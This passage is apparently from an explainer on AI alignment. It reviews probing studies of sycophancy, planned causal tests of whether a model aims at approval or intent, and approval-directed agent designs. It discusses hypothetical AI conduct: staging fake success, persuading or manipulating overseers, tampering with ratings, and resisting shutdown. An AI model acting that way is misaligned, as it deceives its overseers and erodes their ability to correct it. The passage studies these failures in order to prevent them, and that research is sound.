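In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe trained on them could learn to track either. Testing the probe on Bob's prompts shows which it learned. Mallen and colleagues scored probes by AUROC, as Roger and colleagues did, and placed each score on a scale from a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels (0%) to one trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts (100%). The best probe recovered 89% of this gap, so it mostly tracked the correct answer.

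In a harder test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Overseers who can only check easy cases are in a similar position.

| Probe | How it finds a direction | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Fits weights to the labels | 68% |
| Difference in means | Subtracts the average activations of false cases from those of true ones | 69% |
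| Linear discriminant analysis | Also takes account of how the activations vary within each class | 60% |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Fits weights to the activations for both possible answers | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | Compares averages using both possible answers | 72% |
| Contrast-consistent search | Minimises the loss above | 54% |
| Top principal component | Finds the direction in which the two answers' activations differ most | 54% |

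The best probe had an AUROC of 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on correct labels in Bob's own prompts, it scored about 0.86, nearly the same as in Alice's. Training the model to answer as Bob had therefore changed its answers without removing much of its information about which answers were correct. A simple anomaly detector that used the probes' outputs could also usually tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's.

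Probes on middle layers tended to keep tracking the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best layer's probe on the kind of question it was trained on.

The two methods at the bottom of the table rarely switched to the model's output, which counts in their favour. But their shares fell to 15% and 36% when Mallen and colleagues trained them on all the questions, so their supposed advantage, that they can learn from hard questions without labels, did not help. On Mistral 7B, varying the wording of the prompts reduced the share for contrast-consistent search from 67% to about zero, while the share for the best method in the table fell only from 87% to 83%.

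These results make it plausible that a model which simulates someone's mistakes still holds readable knowledge of the truth. However, they don't separate the truth from the opinion of the person who supplied the labels, because Alice is right about the hard questions too. A probe trained on her answers to easy questions could have learned either what is true or what Alice would say, and the experiment could not have shown which. Real overseers are more like someone who is right about easy questions and wrong about some hard ones.

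### Truth and what a person believes

More recent studies put a person's false belief into the prompt. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models multiple-choice questions, each with a user's wrong opinion about the answer. The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average, with a range of 46.6% to 95.1% across models.

The difference between users who claimed to be beginners and those who claimed to be professors was at most 4.4 percentage points. If the models had treated the user's opinion as evidence about the answer, they should have given a professor's opinion more weight. The small difference suggests that they were deferring to the user rather than reconsidering the answer, though it doesn't show that they were aiming for approval. Some of the seven models, such as Pythia, had no training on human ratings, so part of the effect probably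 comes from repeating an answer in the prompt.

Truth probes do badly at detecting such deference. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a biography of an expert user who stated an answer. They paired cases where the model abandoned its original answer for the user's with cases where it didn't. Probes trained on one kind of ordinary truth, such as definitions or facts about fictional worlds, worked well on the other kinds. On the sycophantic answers, their AUROC was about 0.55, barely better than guessing.

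The information was still present inside the model. A probe trained on sycophantic answers recognised new ones with an AUROC above 0.95, and a probe trained on every kind of example did well on all of them. But to find the direction, researchers needed examples in which they knew the model had said something false to agree with someone. Overseers can collect these in cases they can check, and would have to hope that the probe also works in the others.

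Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) ran a similar test in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*. They trained one probe to recognise when a model gives in to a false factual claim, and another to recognise when it gives up a neutral position to endorse the user's opinion. Applying the first probe to opinions is roughly like moving from checkable to uncheckable cases, because opinions can't be checked against the facts.

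| Model | Factual probe on facts | Factual probe on opinions | Opinion probe on opinions | Opinion probe on facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The factual probe transferred to opinions in Gemma but hardly at all in Llama. Overseers could not know in advance whether it would transfer in their own model. Baez and colleagues also warn that some differences between their sets of conversations may be unrelated to sycophancy.

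Training on human preferences may make the problem worse. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base models. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Learning to treat agreement with the user as separate from truth would naturally cause this drop, but the drop is also compatible with the chat models having learned a habit.

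In all these studies the user states the belief outright, but a model that aims at approval has to predict what people will believe from the evidence they see. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Zhu and colleagues that is closer to this case. In the standard story, Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard, and someone moves it to a green one while he is away. The overseers in the SmartVault can likewise miss a change and be left with a false belief. Zhu and colleagues trained probes on two models with about seven billion parameters and found separate signs of what the character believes and what the reader knows.

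The same source cautions that models which correctly predict someone's beliefs don't always act in line with the prediction. So finding the overseers' belief inside a model doesn't show that the model's plans depend on that belief.

### Which representation a choice depends on

Finding both the facts and the overseers' belief inside a model doesn't reveal its pointer either. Both are useful to a model whichever pointer it has, so probes for them could give the same readings in either case.

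Such probes could still improve oversight as AI assistants do, by exposing staged results. Suppose a probe wrongly flags honest work 5% of the time, and Bob, the head of the company, rejects whatever it flags. Expected approval for plan A, the honest attempt, then falls from 0.90 to 0.855. The probe therefore has to catch about 14% of staged results, instead of the 9% needed without false flags, before plan A has higher expected approval than plan B, the staged success. As with assistants, the model can then favor plan A without any change in its goal.

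To learn about the pointer, researchers would have to change each representation separately and see which change alters the plan. Suppose a model is choosing how to tidy Bob's database, and it represents both that plan B will lose the records and that Bob will think they survived. Researchers could first change only the representation of what happens to the records, then only the representation of what Bob will believe.

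| What the researchers make the model represent about plan B | Model that aims at intent | Model that aims at approval | Model with a habit of staging |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Chooses A | Chooses B | Chooses B |
| The records will survive | Switches to B | Stays with B | Stays with B |
| Bob will notice the loss | Stays with A | Switches to A | Stays with B |

The last column matters because this test could show whether the models had a goal or only a habit, which the experiments on misleading people did not establish.

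Suppose researchers lower, in small steps, a model's internal estimate of the chance that Bob will approve of plan B. If the model aims at approval, it should switch to plan A when the estimate drops below 0.90, which is plan A's expected approval. If the task is so hard that plan A works only 30% of the time, the switch should come at 0.30. Merely disrupting the model would be unlikely to shift the threshold in this way.

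The test has an advantage over paired tasks, where a model may behave well in case there is a secret check. Researchers could directly change the model's estimate of the chance that anyone will ever find out, so they would not have to build a convincing situation in which nobody does.

One difficulty is that the facts the model represents influence its prediction of Bob's belief. If researchers make the model represent that plan A will destroy records, it will also predict that Bob's staff will notice, and it will drop plan A whichever pointer it has. To prevent this, researchers can record the representation of Bob's belief in an undisturbed run and restore it after changing the represented facts, a technique called activation patching.

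Bob's belief can also matter to a model that aims only to serve him. If he will delete the backups once he thinks the job is done, believing this falsely does harm, so the model should take his belief into account. The test therefore needs tasks in which nothing further depends on what Bob believes.

Even a clean result would not distinguish intent from informed approval. If Bob knew every relevant fact, he would object to lost records, so both targets change when the facts change. To separate them, the test would need a plan like D, which changes Bob's mind, and two more representations, one of what he wanted before and one of what he will want afterwards.

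### Experiments on half of the test

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to the first change, though it concerns answers rather than plans. It examines attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one place in a text to another, in twelve models from five companies. Pandey ranked the heads by how much their output changed between true and false statements, and separately by how much it changed between users with correct and incorrect opinions. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 appeared in both rankings. The median overlap across the twelve models was 67%.

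Pandey then silenced the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B. The rate at which the model agreed with users' false beliefs rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging whether statements were true barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that these heads control deference, not knowledge, and that a model that agrees with a user's false belief has still registered the error.

The large change in agreement indicates that the model's answers to users depend on an internal signal of error. But the unchanged accuracy means that Pandey left the model's knowledge intact and did something closer to disconnecting it from the answer. The experiment also did not hold constant the model's prediction of the user's reaction, and a model that aimed at approval might use a signal of error to judge whether the user would be annoyed later. On Qwen3 8B, the unchanged accuracy shows little, because it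 was 50% before and after, which is what guessing would give on true-or-false statements.

Wang and colleagues describe the process differently. They read off the answer a model would give if it stopped at each layer. When the user stated a wrong opinion to Llama 3.1 8B, the user's answer took over at around layer 19, and the correct answer never built up the lead it had when the user gave no opinion. Both accounts can be right, because a model may represent a claim as false without ever favouring the correct answer.

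Other work is relevant to the second change, which alters the represented belief. Wang and colleagues found that replacing activations at the critical layers can reduce sycophancy. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) compares matched prompts with and without the user's belief, isolates a direction that represents the belief, and subtracts it. It counts agreement as sycophantic only when the model would have answered differently if the prompt had left out the user's belief. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, report that sycophantic and genuine agreement lie along different directions, and that researchers can strengthen or weaken either without affecting the other. This result is encouraging because plan A and plan B also differ in why the overseers end up satisfied.

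A full test would make both changes in one model while it chooses between plans. A good first subject would be a model whose goal researchers already know, such as one they trained to exploit its rater's errors, which then also exploited errors it had only read about.

Pandey's training results are a reason to want such a test. When Meta updated Llama 3.1 70B to version 3.3, sycophancy fell to about a tenth of its former rate, but the shared heads remained. Pandey's own training against sycophancy reduced it by 93% in one model and 46% in another, but barely changed how well the probes carried over between tasks. Better behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a model's representation of truth and deference has changed.

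### Readings that fit the labels by accident

All of this assumes that researchers have correctly identified what a pattern of activations represents, and they may not have. A network has so many activations that there are usually many ways to interpret them that fit every label. With 8,192 weights, a linear probe can typically fit any labelling of 1,200 statements, including a random one. Researchers might therefore match "the diamond is in the vault" to activity that has nothing to do with diamonds but happened to occur in the labelled cases where the diamond was there.

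Testing on new statements rules out most accidental matches of this kind, but not probes that match the truth for a systematic reason. For example, a probe that tracks whether the overseers will believe the diamond is there still matches the truth in every case that can be checked. Mallen and colleagues tried ten million probes with random weights and found that directions that separate true from false reasonably well are fairly common, including some that follow the model's output instead. A probe may also detect only the wording. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), a study of detecting sycophancy while models reason, reports that classifiers given only the text beat the probes by 8.7% on one model.

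Causal tests reduce the number of possible readings, because a pattern that only coincides with the truth should make no systematic difference when researchers change it. One way to make the change, which *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) applies to heads that represent beliefs, is to add

α × σ<sub>*h*</sub> × *θ*

to a head's activations. Here *θ* is the probe's direction, σ<sub>*h*</sub> is how much the activations normally vary along it, and α sets the strength. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) finds that some attention heads respond to this kind of steering better than other parts of a model do.

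Such tests have already distinguished between readings that looked equally good. Ying and colleagues found one direction that predicted truth across every kind of statement they tested, and others that worked for only one kind. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering along the specific directions made the model favour correct answers slightly more on average, while steering along the general one made it favour them slightly less. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a blend of specific ones, and that the model never uses the blend. Mallen and colleagues similarly found that the difference-in-means direction affected a model's output far more than the logistic regression direction, although the two predicted truth about equally well.

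But a causal test can mislead too. Pushing a model towards "the records will survive" may also push it towards "this is going well", and either could change the plan. Pandey checked for one such problem by silencing random heads with equally strong outputs.

Another difficulty is that large models may hold the same information in several places. In Pandey's models with about 70 billion parameters, disabling the shared heads no longer showed that the model needed them, though other interventions on the same signal still had an effect. If researchers changed one representation of Bob's belief and the plan stayed the same, the model might be ignoring his belief or reading it from somewhere else.

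## Making approval the target on purpose

Some researchers would deliberately build AI systems to aim at approval, rather than treat that aim as a fault to prevent or detect. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the ELK report, proposed an agent that takes whatever action its overseer would approve of most and argued that such an agent would accept correction more readily than one that pursues a goal for the world.

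### The approval-directed agent

In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano defines the agent as one that estimates how good its human operator would consider each action "upon reflection" and takes the action with the highest estimate. The operator judges the action itself rather than its visible result.

He argues that the agent would be corrigible in the older sense of tolerating correction. An agent that wants to learn everything about its user's wishes might consider taking the user's brain apart to read its information. An approval-directed agent would reject this plan because it could easily predict that the user would object. An agent that pursues good outcomes has a reason to disobey an order to switch itself off if it believes it could do more good by continuing to run. Even with the same belief, an approval-directed agent would switch itself off if the user would rate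 that action higher.

An agent that seeks approval should avoid the worst actions even if its model of people is crude. Arbital's *Act based agents* points out that an agent needs only the vaguest understanding of humans to guess that they would not approve of being killed.

Christiano concedes that the design doesn't explain how a reasoner should doubt its own reasoning. It leaves that to the overseer, so an agent with a careless overseer will be careless too.

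A more recent design aims for a similar willingness to be corrected without making approval the target. In *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), an agent predicts the reward each action would earn if it could block changes to its goal at no cost. It then receives that predicted reward even when it accepts the changes, so it gains nothing by resisting them. The paper reports that this produced corrigible behaviour in small grid worlds, and in language models that received the goal in a prompt. But if the original goal was to win Bob's approval, the new agent might still make its results look better than they were, even though it would let Bob switch it off.

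### Predicted approval and caused approval

An agent can use approval by acting so that people will approve later, or by asking what they would say now about the action it is considering.

Plan D, in which the model changes the overseers' minds, shows the difference. Suppose the model leaves Bob's database untidy and sends him articles arguing that tidy databases don't matter. This has a 95% chance of making him content with the mess by the end of the month, while plan A, honest work, has a 90% chance of satisfying him. An agent that acts to cause approval therefore sends the articles. An approval-directed agent goes by the rating Bob would give today, before he reads any of the articles, and making him easier to please later doesn't raise that rating. He would give plan D a 0 because it changes his mind instead of doing the work, so the agent chooses plan A.

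The approval-directed agent also considers its actions one at a time. It sends the first article only if Bob would approve of sending it, whereas an agent that plans for future ratings may send a harmless first article because it prepares Bob for the fifth.

*MONA* (2025) uses this idea in training. The reward for each step is

*r*<sup>I</sup> + *r*<sup>A</sup>

where *r*<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward and *r*<sup>A</sup> is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improved the prospects for later steps. Training optimises each step for this sum alone and ignores the rewards that come later. The agent can still learn to act with foresight, but the foresight comes from the overseer. It has no reason to learn a long scheme that the overseer can't follow, because the eventual payoff never counts towards the earlier steps. Single-step cheating remains, which *MONA* considers easier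 to deal with. A false summary that takes one step to write would be an example.

Predicted approval also doesn't rule out plan B, the staged success. If Bob can't tell from a list of commands that plan B leaves the task undone, he may approve of it today, before anyone has manipulated him.

The distinction is also harder to maintain in training, where real people have to rate real actions. Christiano acknowledges that whenever a person looks at an action, the agent again has an incentive to manipulate, because it may choose actions that distort that person's judgment. He notes that some researchers consider this problem fatal.

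Another risk is that an action tampers with its own rating. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) has the agent ask for feedback on a separately chosen action instead of the one it is carrying out. Suppose an agent tries honest work and tampering equally often, and tampering turns any rating recorded at that moment into a top mark. An untampered rating is 0.90 for honest work and 0 for tampering.

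| Action being rated | Average if people rate the action taken | Average if people rate a separately chosen action |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Tampering | 1.00 | 0.50 |

In the last column, tampering corrupts half of the ratings of each action, so it can no longer raise its average rating above that of honest work. This calculation assumes that the choice of which action to rate is independent of the action taken, and that the damage ends when the tampering does. The method would not help if the description of an action were enough to mislead Bob.

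### Whose beliefs should an agent act on?

Approval has another advantage over intent, which concerns disagreements about facts. In *Policy Alignment* (2018), Abram Demski imagines a perfectly rational person with a utility function *U*<sub>H</sub> and probabilities *P*<sub>H</sub>. An AI knows the utility function exactly but has its own probabilities, *P*<sub>AI</sub>. In simplified form, it could score an action *a* in either of these ways:

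- Value learning: the sum, over every possible state *s*, of *P*<sub>AI</sub>(*s* | *a*) × *U*<sub>H</sub>(*s*)
- Policy alignment: the sum, over every possible state *s*, of *P*<sub>H</sub>(*s* | *a*) × *U*<sub>H</sub>(*s*)

In the second formula, *a* stands for the AI taking the action given the information it now has, so the person judges a policy for using that information.

Demski's main example is a plan that the AI expects to go well and people expect to go badly, with no time to find out who is right. Doing nothing is worth 0, a good result 1, and a bad one −1. If the AI gives the plan a 90% chance of going well, the plan scores 0.8 under value learning. If people give it a 20% chance, it scores −0.6 under policy alignment. The value learner therefore goes ahead with a plan that people would have forbidden.

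This also applies to the pointer to intent, which multiplies the model's own probabilities *Q* by how well each state fits the overseers' intentions. A model could understand exactly what Bob wanted and still do something he would have stopped. One could reply that Bob also intends to be consulted about important decisions, so a model serving his intentions would take this into account. Demski considers a similar reply but doubts that a person's utility function would always include a wish for AI to act on human beliefs.

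He also argues that behaviour alone can't separate beliefs from values. Someone who ignores a possibility may think it very unlikely or may not care what happens if it comes true, and would make the same choices either way. An AI that follows policy alignment needs only the combination of the two.

A commenter objects that an AI which knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, even if it has no time to explain and its user thinks lottery tickets are a waste of money. Demski replies that if the user considers the AI reliable about lotteries, the user would approve of a policy of buying tickets in such cases, and otherwise the user has no reason to want the AI to buy one. This seems right, but it means an AI can act on superior knowledge only where people have grounds to trust it.

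The commenter also asks what happens if the AI explains its plan and the person then agrees. The AI would be acting on beliefs it had helped to form, which the commenter calls "alignment to a thing that I can manipulate". Like approval-direction, policy alignment therefore needs to fix whose beliefs count before the AI begins to influence them. Demski regards the two proposals as similar but distinct.

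### A stand-in for the overseer

Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) presents approval-directed agents as a partial answer to wireheading. The easy problem, as he calls it, is that an agent which maximises the output of its reward system has a reason to tamper with that system. Designers can avoid this by having the agent judge plans with its current utility function, which gives a low score to rewriting that function. The hard problem is that an agent can manipulate a human judge instead. An approval-directed agent applies the same solution by judging plans by the current human's approval, and that human would object to a plan that involves brainwashing.

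Demski lists two unsolved difficulties, which Steven Byrnes discusses in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026). No real person could inspect every plan an AI considers. Byrnes estimates that useful work would require billions or trillions of evaluations, and the AI would describe its plans in terms people can't read. The AI would therefore have to consult a learned model of the overseer, and that model could be wrong.

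Searching for the best action makes such errors more dangerous. If the stand-in wrongly gives a top rating to one bad action in a million, an agent that considers a billion bad actions will find about 1,000 with top ratings and prefer them to lower-rated honest work. A rough understanding of people would still be enough to rule out killing them, but might not exclude a subtly damaging way to tidy a database.

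More examples would not necessarily correct the stand-in, because "whatever people labelled" always fits the labels at least as well as the intended concept does, as with the strawberry on the pedestal. Demski considers an AI that learns from labelled cases what counts as building a bridge, and suggests asking people about imaginary worlds in which bridges get built but nobody labels them. For the database, Bob could judge imagined cases in which nobody ever rates the work. This would work only if the AI could describe those cases in terms Bob understands.

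An accurate stand-in for the overseer is a human simulator, which is what the designers want here. It reproduces the overseer's verdict, including any mistake the overseer would make for lack of information.

That lack of information also limits what the agent can do. Byrnes imagines an AI that is inventing nanotechnology and considers an experiment on "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase that means nothing to its supervisor. An imitation of that supervisor can't judge whether the experiment is a good idea, whereas an agent that plans by outcomes would work out whether it would succeed. On a smaller scale, an approval-directed agent would reject the quiet plan because its overseers underrate that plan.

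Byrnes finds a precedent for approval-direction in human pride. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex wants Hugh's approval but doesn't want to win it by pretending to be honest, because the Hugh he imagines is appalled by that plan. This suggests that such a motive can exist in a generally intelligent mind. It doesn't show that the motive would keep an AI safe once the AI became far more capable than its supervisor, and Byrnes says he doesn't know whether the idea leads to a solution. A commenter points out that nothing corrects imagined approval if it diverges from what is good.

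### What true answers would add

Christiano's case for approval depends on overseers knowing everything the AI knows when they judge an action, but he argues that they don't need to know more than that. Suppose a diamond is in one of two boxes, and the AI's evidence makes box A 80% likely. An overseer without that evidence rates both choices equally and so gives the AI no guidance, while an overseer with it prefers box A. The overseer doesn't need to know where the diamond actually is, because the AI doesn't know either.

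Judging an action is therefore much easier than judging an entire future, which might require wisdom that nobody yet has. But Christiano expects the people who supply ratings for training to have perhaps a week with existing AI systems, and he leaves open whether that is enough to learn what the agent knows. A solution to ELK would help them learn it. With true answers, Bob would learn that plan B leaves the records in a mess and rate it at 0 instead of 0.99. He would also learn that the quiet plan will probably succeed, and raise its rating from 0.5 to 0.95.

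True answers could even reduce the loss of capability. With narrow ELK, the supervisor could learn whether the device will work and whether anyone will be hurt, though not how plasma resonances work if the supervisor lacks the concepts. The supervisor could then approve an experiment for its expected results without understanding the method, so the agent could use more of its own knowledge.

Overseers would still have to ask the right questions. Christiano and colleagues suggest that two AI systems could debate which considerations matter, each questioning the reporter to support its predictions. A debater that aims at approval might choose questions that make a plan look good, but it could no longer answer them falsely.

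### Delegating to later selves

Bob can judge a tidy database once he knows what happened to the records. But when a plan affects the distant future, people may not know what to want even if they have the facts. Deciding whether an alien form of life matters morally, for example, might require concepts that nobody has yet. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask people to say whose judgment they would trust, rather than whether the consequences of an action are good.

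The procedure starts with small comparisons. An AI considers different actions, each leading to a possible world with a slightly different version of the user. If the AI locks the door, tomorrow's user is well fed. If it leaves the door open, tomorrow's user has missed a meal. The user asks the reporter what happened to these people and picks the one they would most trust to make decisions, called *H*<sub>1</sub>. The AI predicts whom *H*<sub>1</sub> would choose, called *H*<sub>2</sub>, then whom *H*<sub>2</sub> would choose, and so on for a long time. It takes the action it predicts the last person in the chain would like best.

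Christiano and colleagues don't require the AI to know in detail what these later people will think, as long as it keeps people safe and able to act on their conclusions.

This is predicted approval with a very long period of reflection, and the final verdict may differ from anything the user intends today. That may be an advantage if the user's intentions rest on confusion. But it is an advantage only if each person chooses a trustworthy successor. Suppose that each daily choice has a 99.9% chance of preserving what the user cares about, and that nobody ever repairs a mistake. After ten years, or about 3,650 choices, the chance that it has survived is

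0.999<sup>3,650</sup> ≈ 2.6%

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that small errors could send the chain off course. They reply that people already run this risk, because people hope to become wiser over many ordinary days, and each day's decisions affect who they will be the next. The calculation also leaves out that people can proceed cautiously and correct some of their errors. The reply is weaker if an AI chooses among many possible tomorrows, because it might find the rare ones in which a small error changes the final verdict.

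### Changes that nobody notices

Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain more paperclips and selects a 10-second advertisement for one person. Five years after watching it, that person decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their life to making them. Nothing in those years looks wrong to them. An AI guided by their later judgment would judge the advertisement a success.

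Narrow ELK would not expose the manipulation. People could use it to learn whether the healthy human on the screen is real, but not whether an influence they don't understand arose by chance or as part of a clever plan. If someone asked whether the advertisement had harmed them, the truthful answer could be "no" in every sense they knew how to ask about.

Christiano and colleagues rely instead on such manipulation being rare. Before choosing an advertisement, the person would have been indifferent between many of them. Suppose 1,000 look equally good and only one leads to a love of paperclips. If the agent consults the person who watched that one, a world full of paperclips gets an approval of 1. If it averages over all 1,000 possible versions of the person, and the other 999 disapprove, approval falls to 0.001, without anyone having to understand how the advertisement works.

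Averaging over possible atmospheres can also give the wrong answer. If people slowly lost their judgment in almost any atmosphere except the normal one, the sane version of a person would count as the exception. Christiano and colleagues would therefore give more weight to conditions like those in which humans evolved and lived. They would not simply favour whatever happens by default, because the default may already include someone else's manipulation.

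Their other safeguard is to have people judge worlds other than their own. This separates what people rate from what may have influenced them, as decoupled approval does. The judges would learn about the other world by asking an AI what it predicts will happen there.

This separation alone doesn't guarantee a good judge. Someone living in the world that plan D creates no longer wants the database tidied, so they would also give plan A a low rating. Suppose an AI considers 100 plans and, for each plan, averages the ratings from people in the other 99 worlds. Assume that plans like D always change people's minds in the same direction, and that all other plans leave what people want unchanged.

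| Plans like D among the 100 | Average rating of plan A | Average rating of plan D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

If manipulation is common among the plans the AI considers, the judges come mostly from manipulated worlds and prefer plan D. An AI that searches for approval might produce this mixture. The proposal therefore depends on how the AI chooses the worlds as well as on who judges them. Christiano and colleagues say formalising these ideas involves many complications, including how to get an AI to predict what would have happened if a rival had acted differently. They consider the approach plausible but not proven.

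### Missing facts and mistaken judges

People may approve of something they didn't intend because they lack information. Even informed approval matches their intent only if they still want what they wanted when they set the task and judge the facts correctly.

| Failure | Cause | What narrow ELK would change |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers approve of staged work | A missing fact | They learn that the task is undone |
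| Overseers reject a quiet plan that would work | A missing fact | They learn that it will probably succeed |
| A confident tone raises a rating | A mistaken judgment | Nothing, if they already know the facts |
| Persuasion changes what overseers want | Changed overseers | They learn about the persuasion but may no longer object |
| An advertisement changes their values unnoticed | Changed overseers | Nothing, because they see only an ordinary advertisement |

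ELK and predicted approval work best together in cases of persuasion. Today's Bob would object to plan D if he understood it. True answers let him understand it, and consulting him in advance ensures that his objection counts. Both safeguards fail with the advertisement, because today's Bob has no objection to watching it and doesn't know what to ask.
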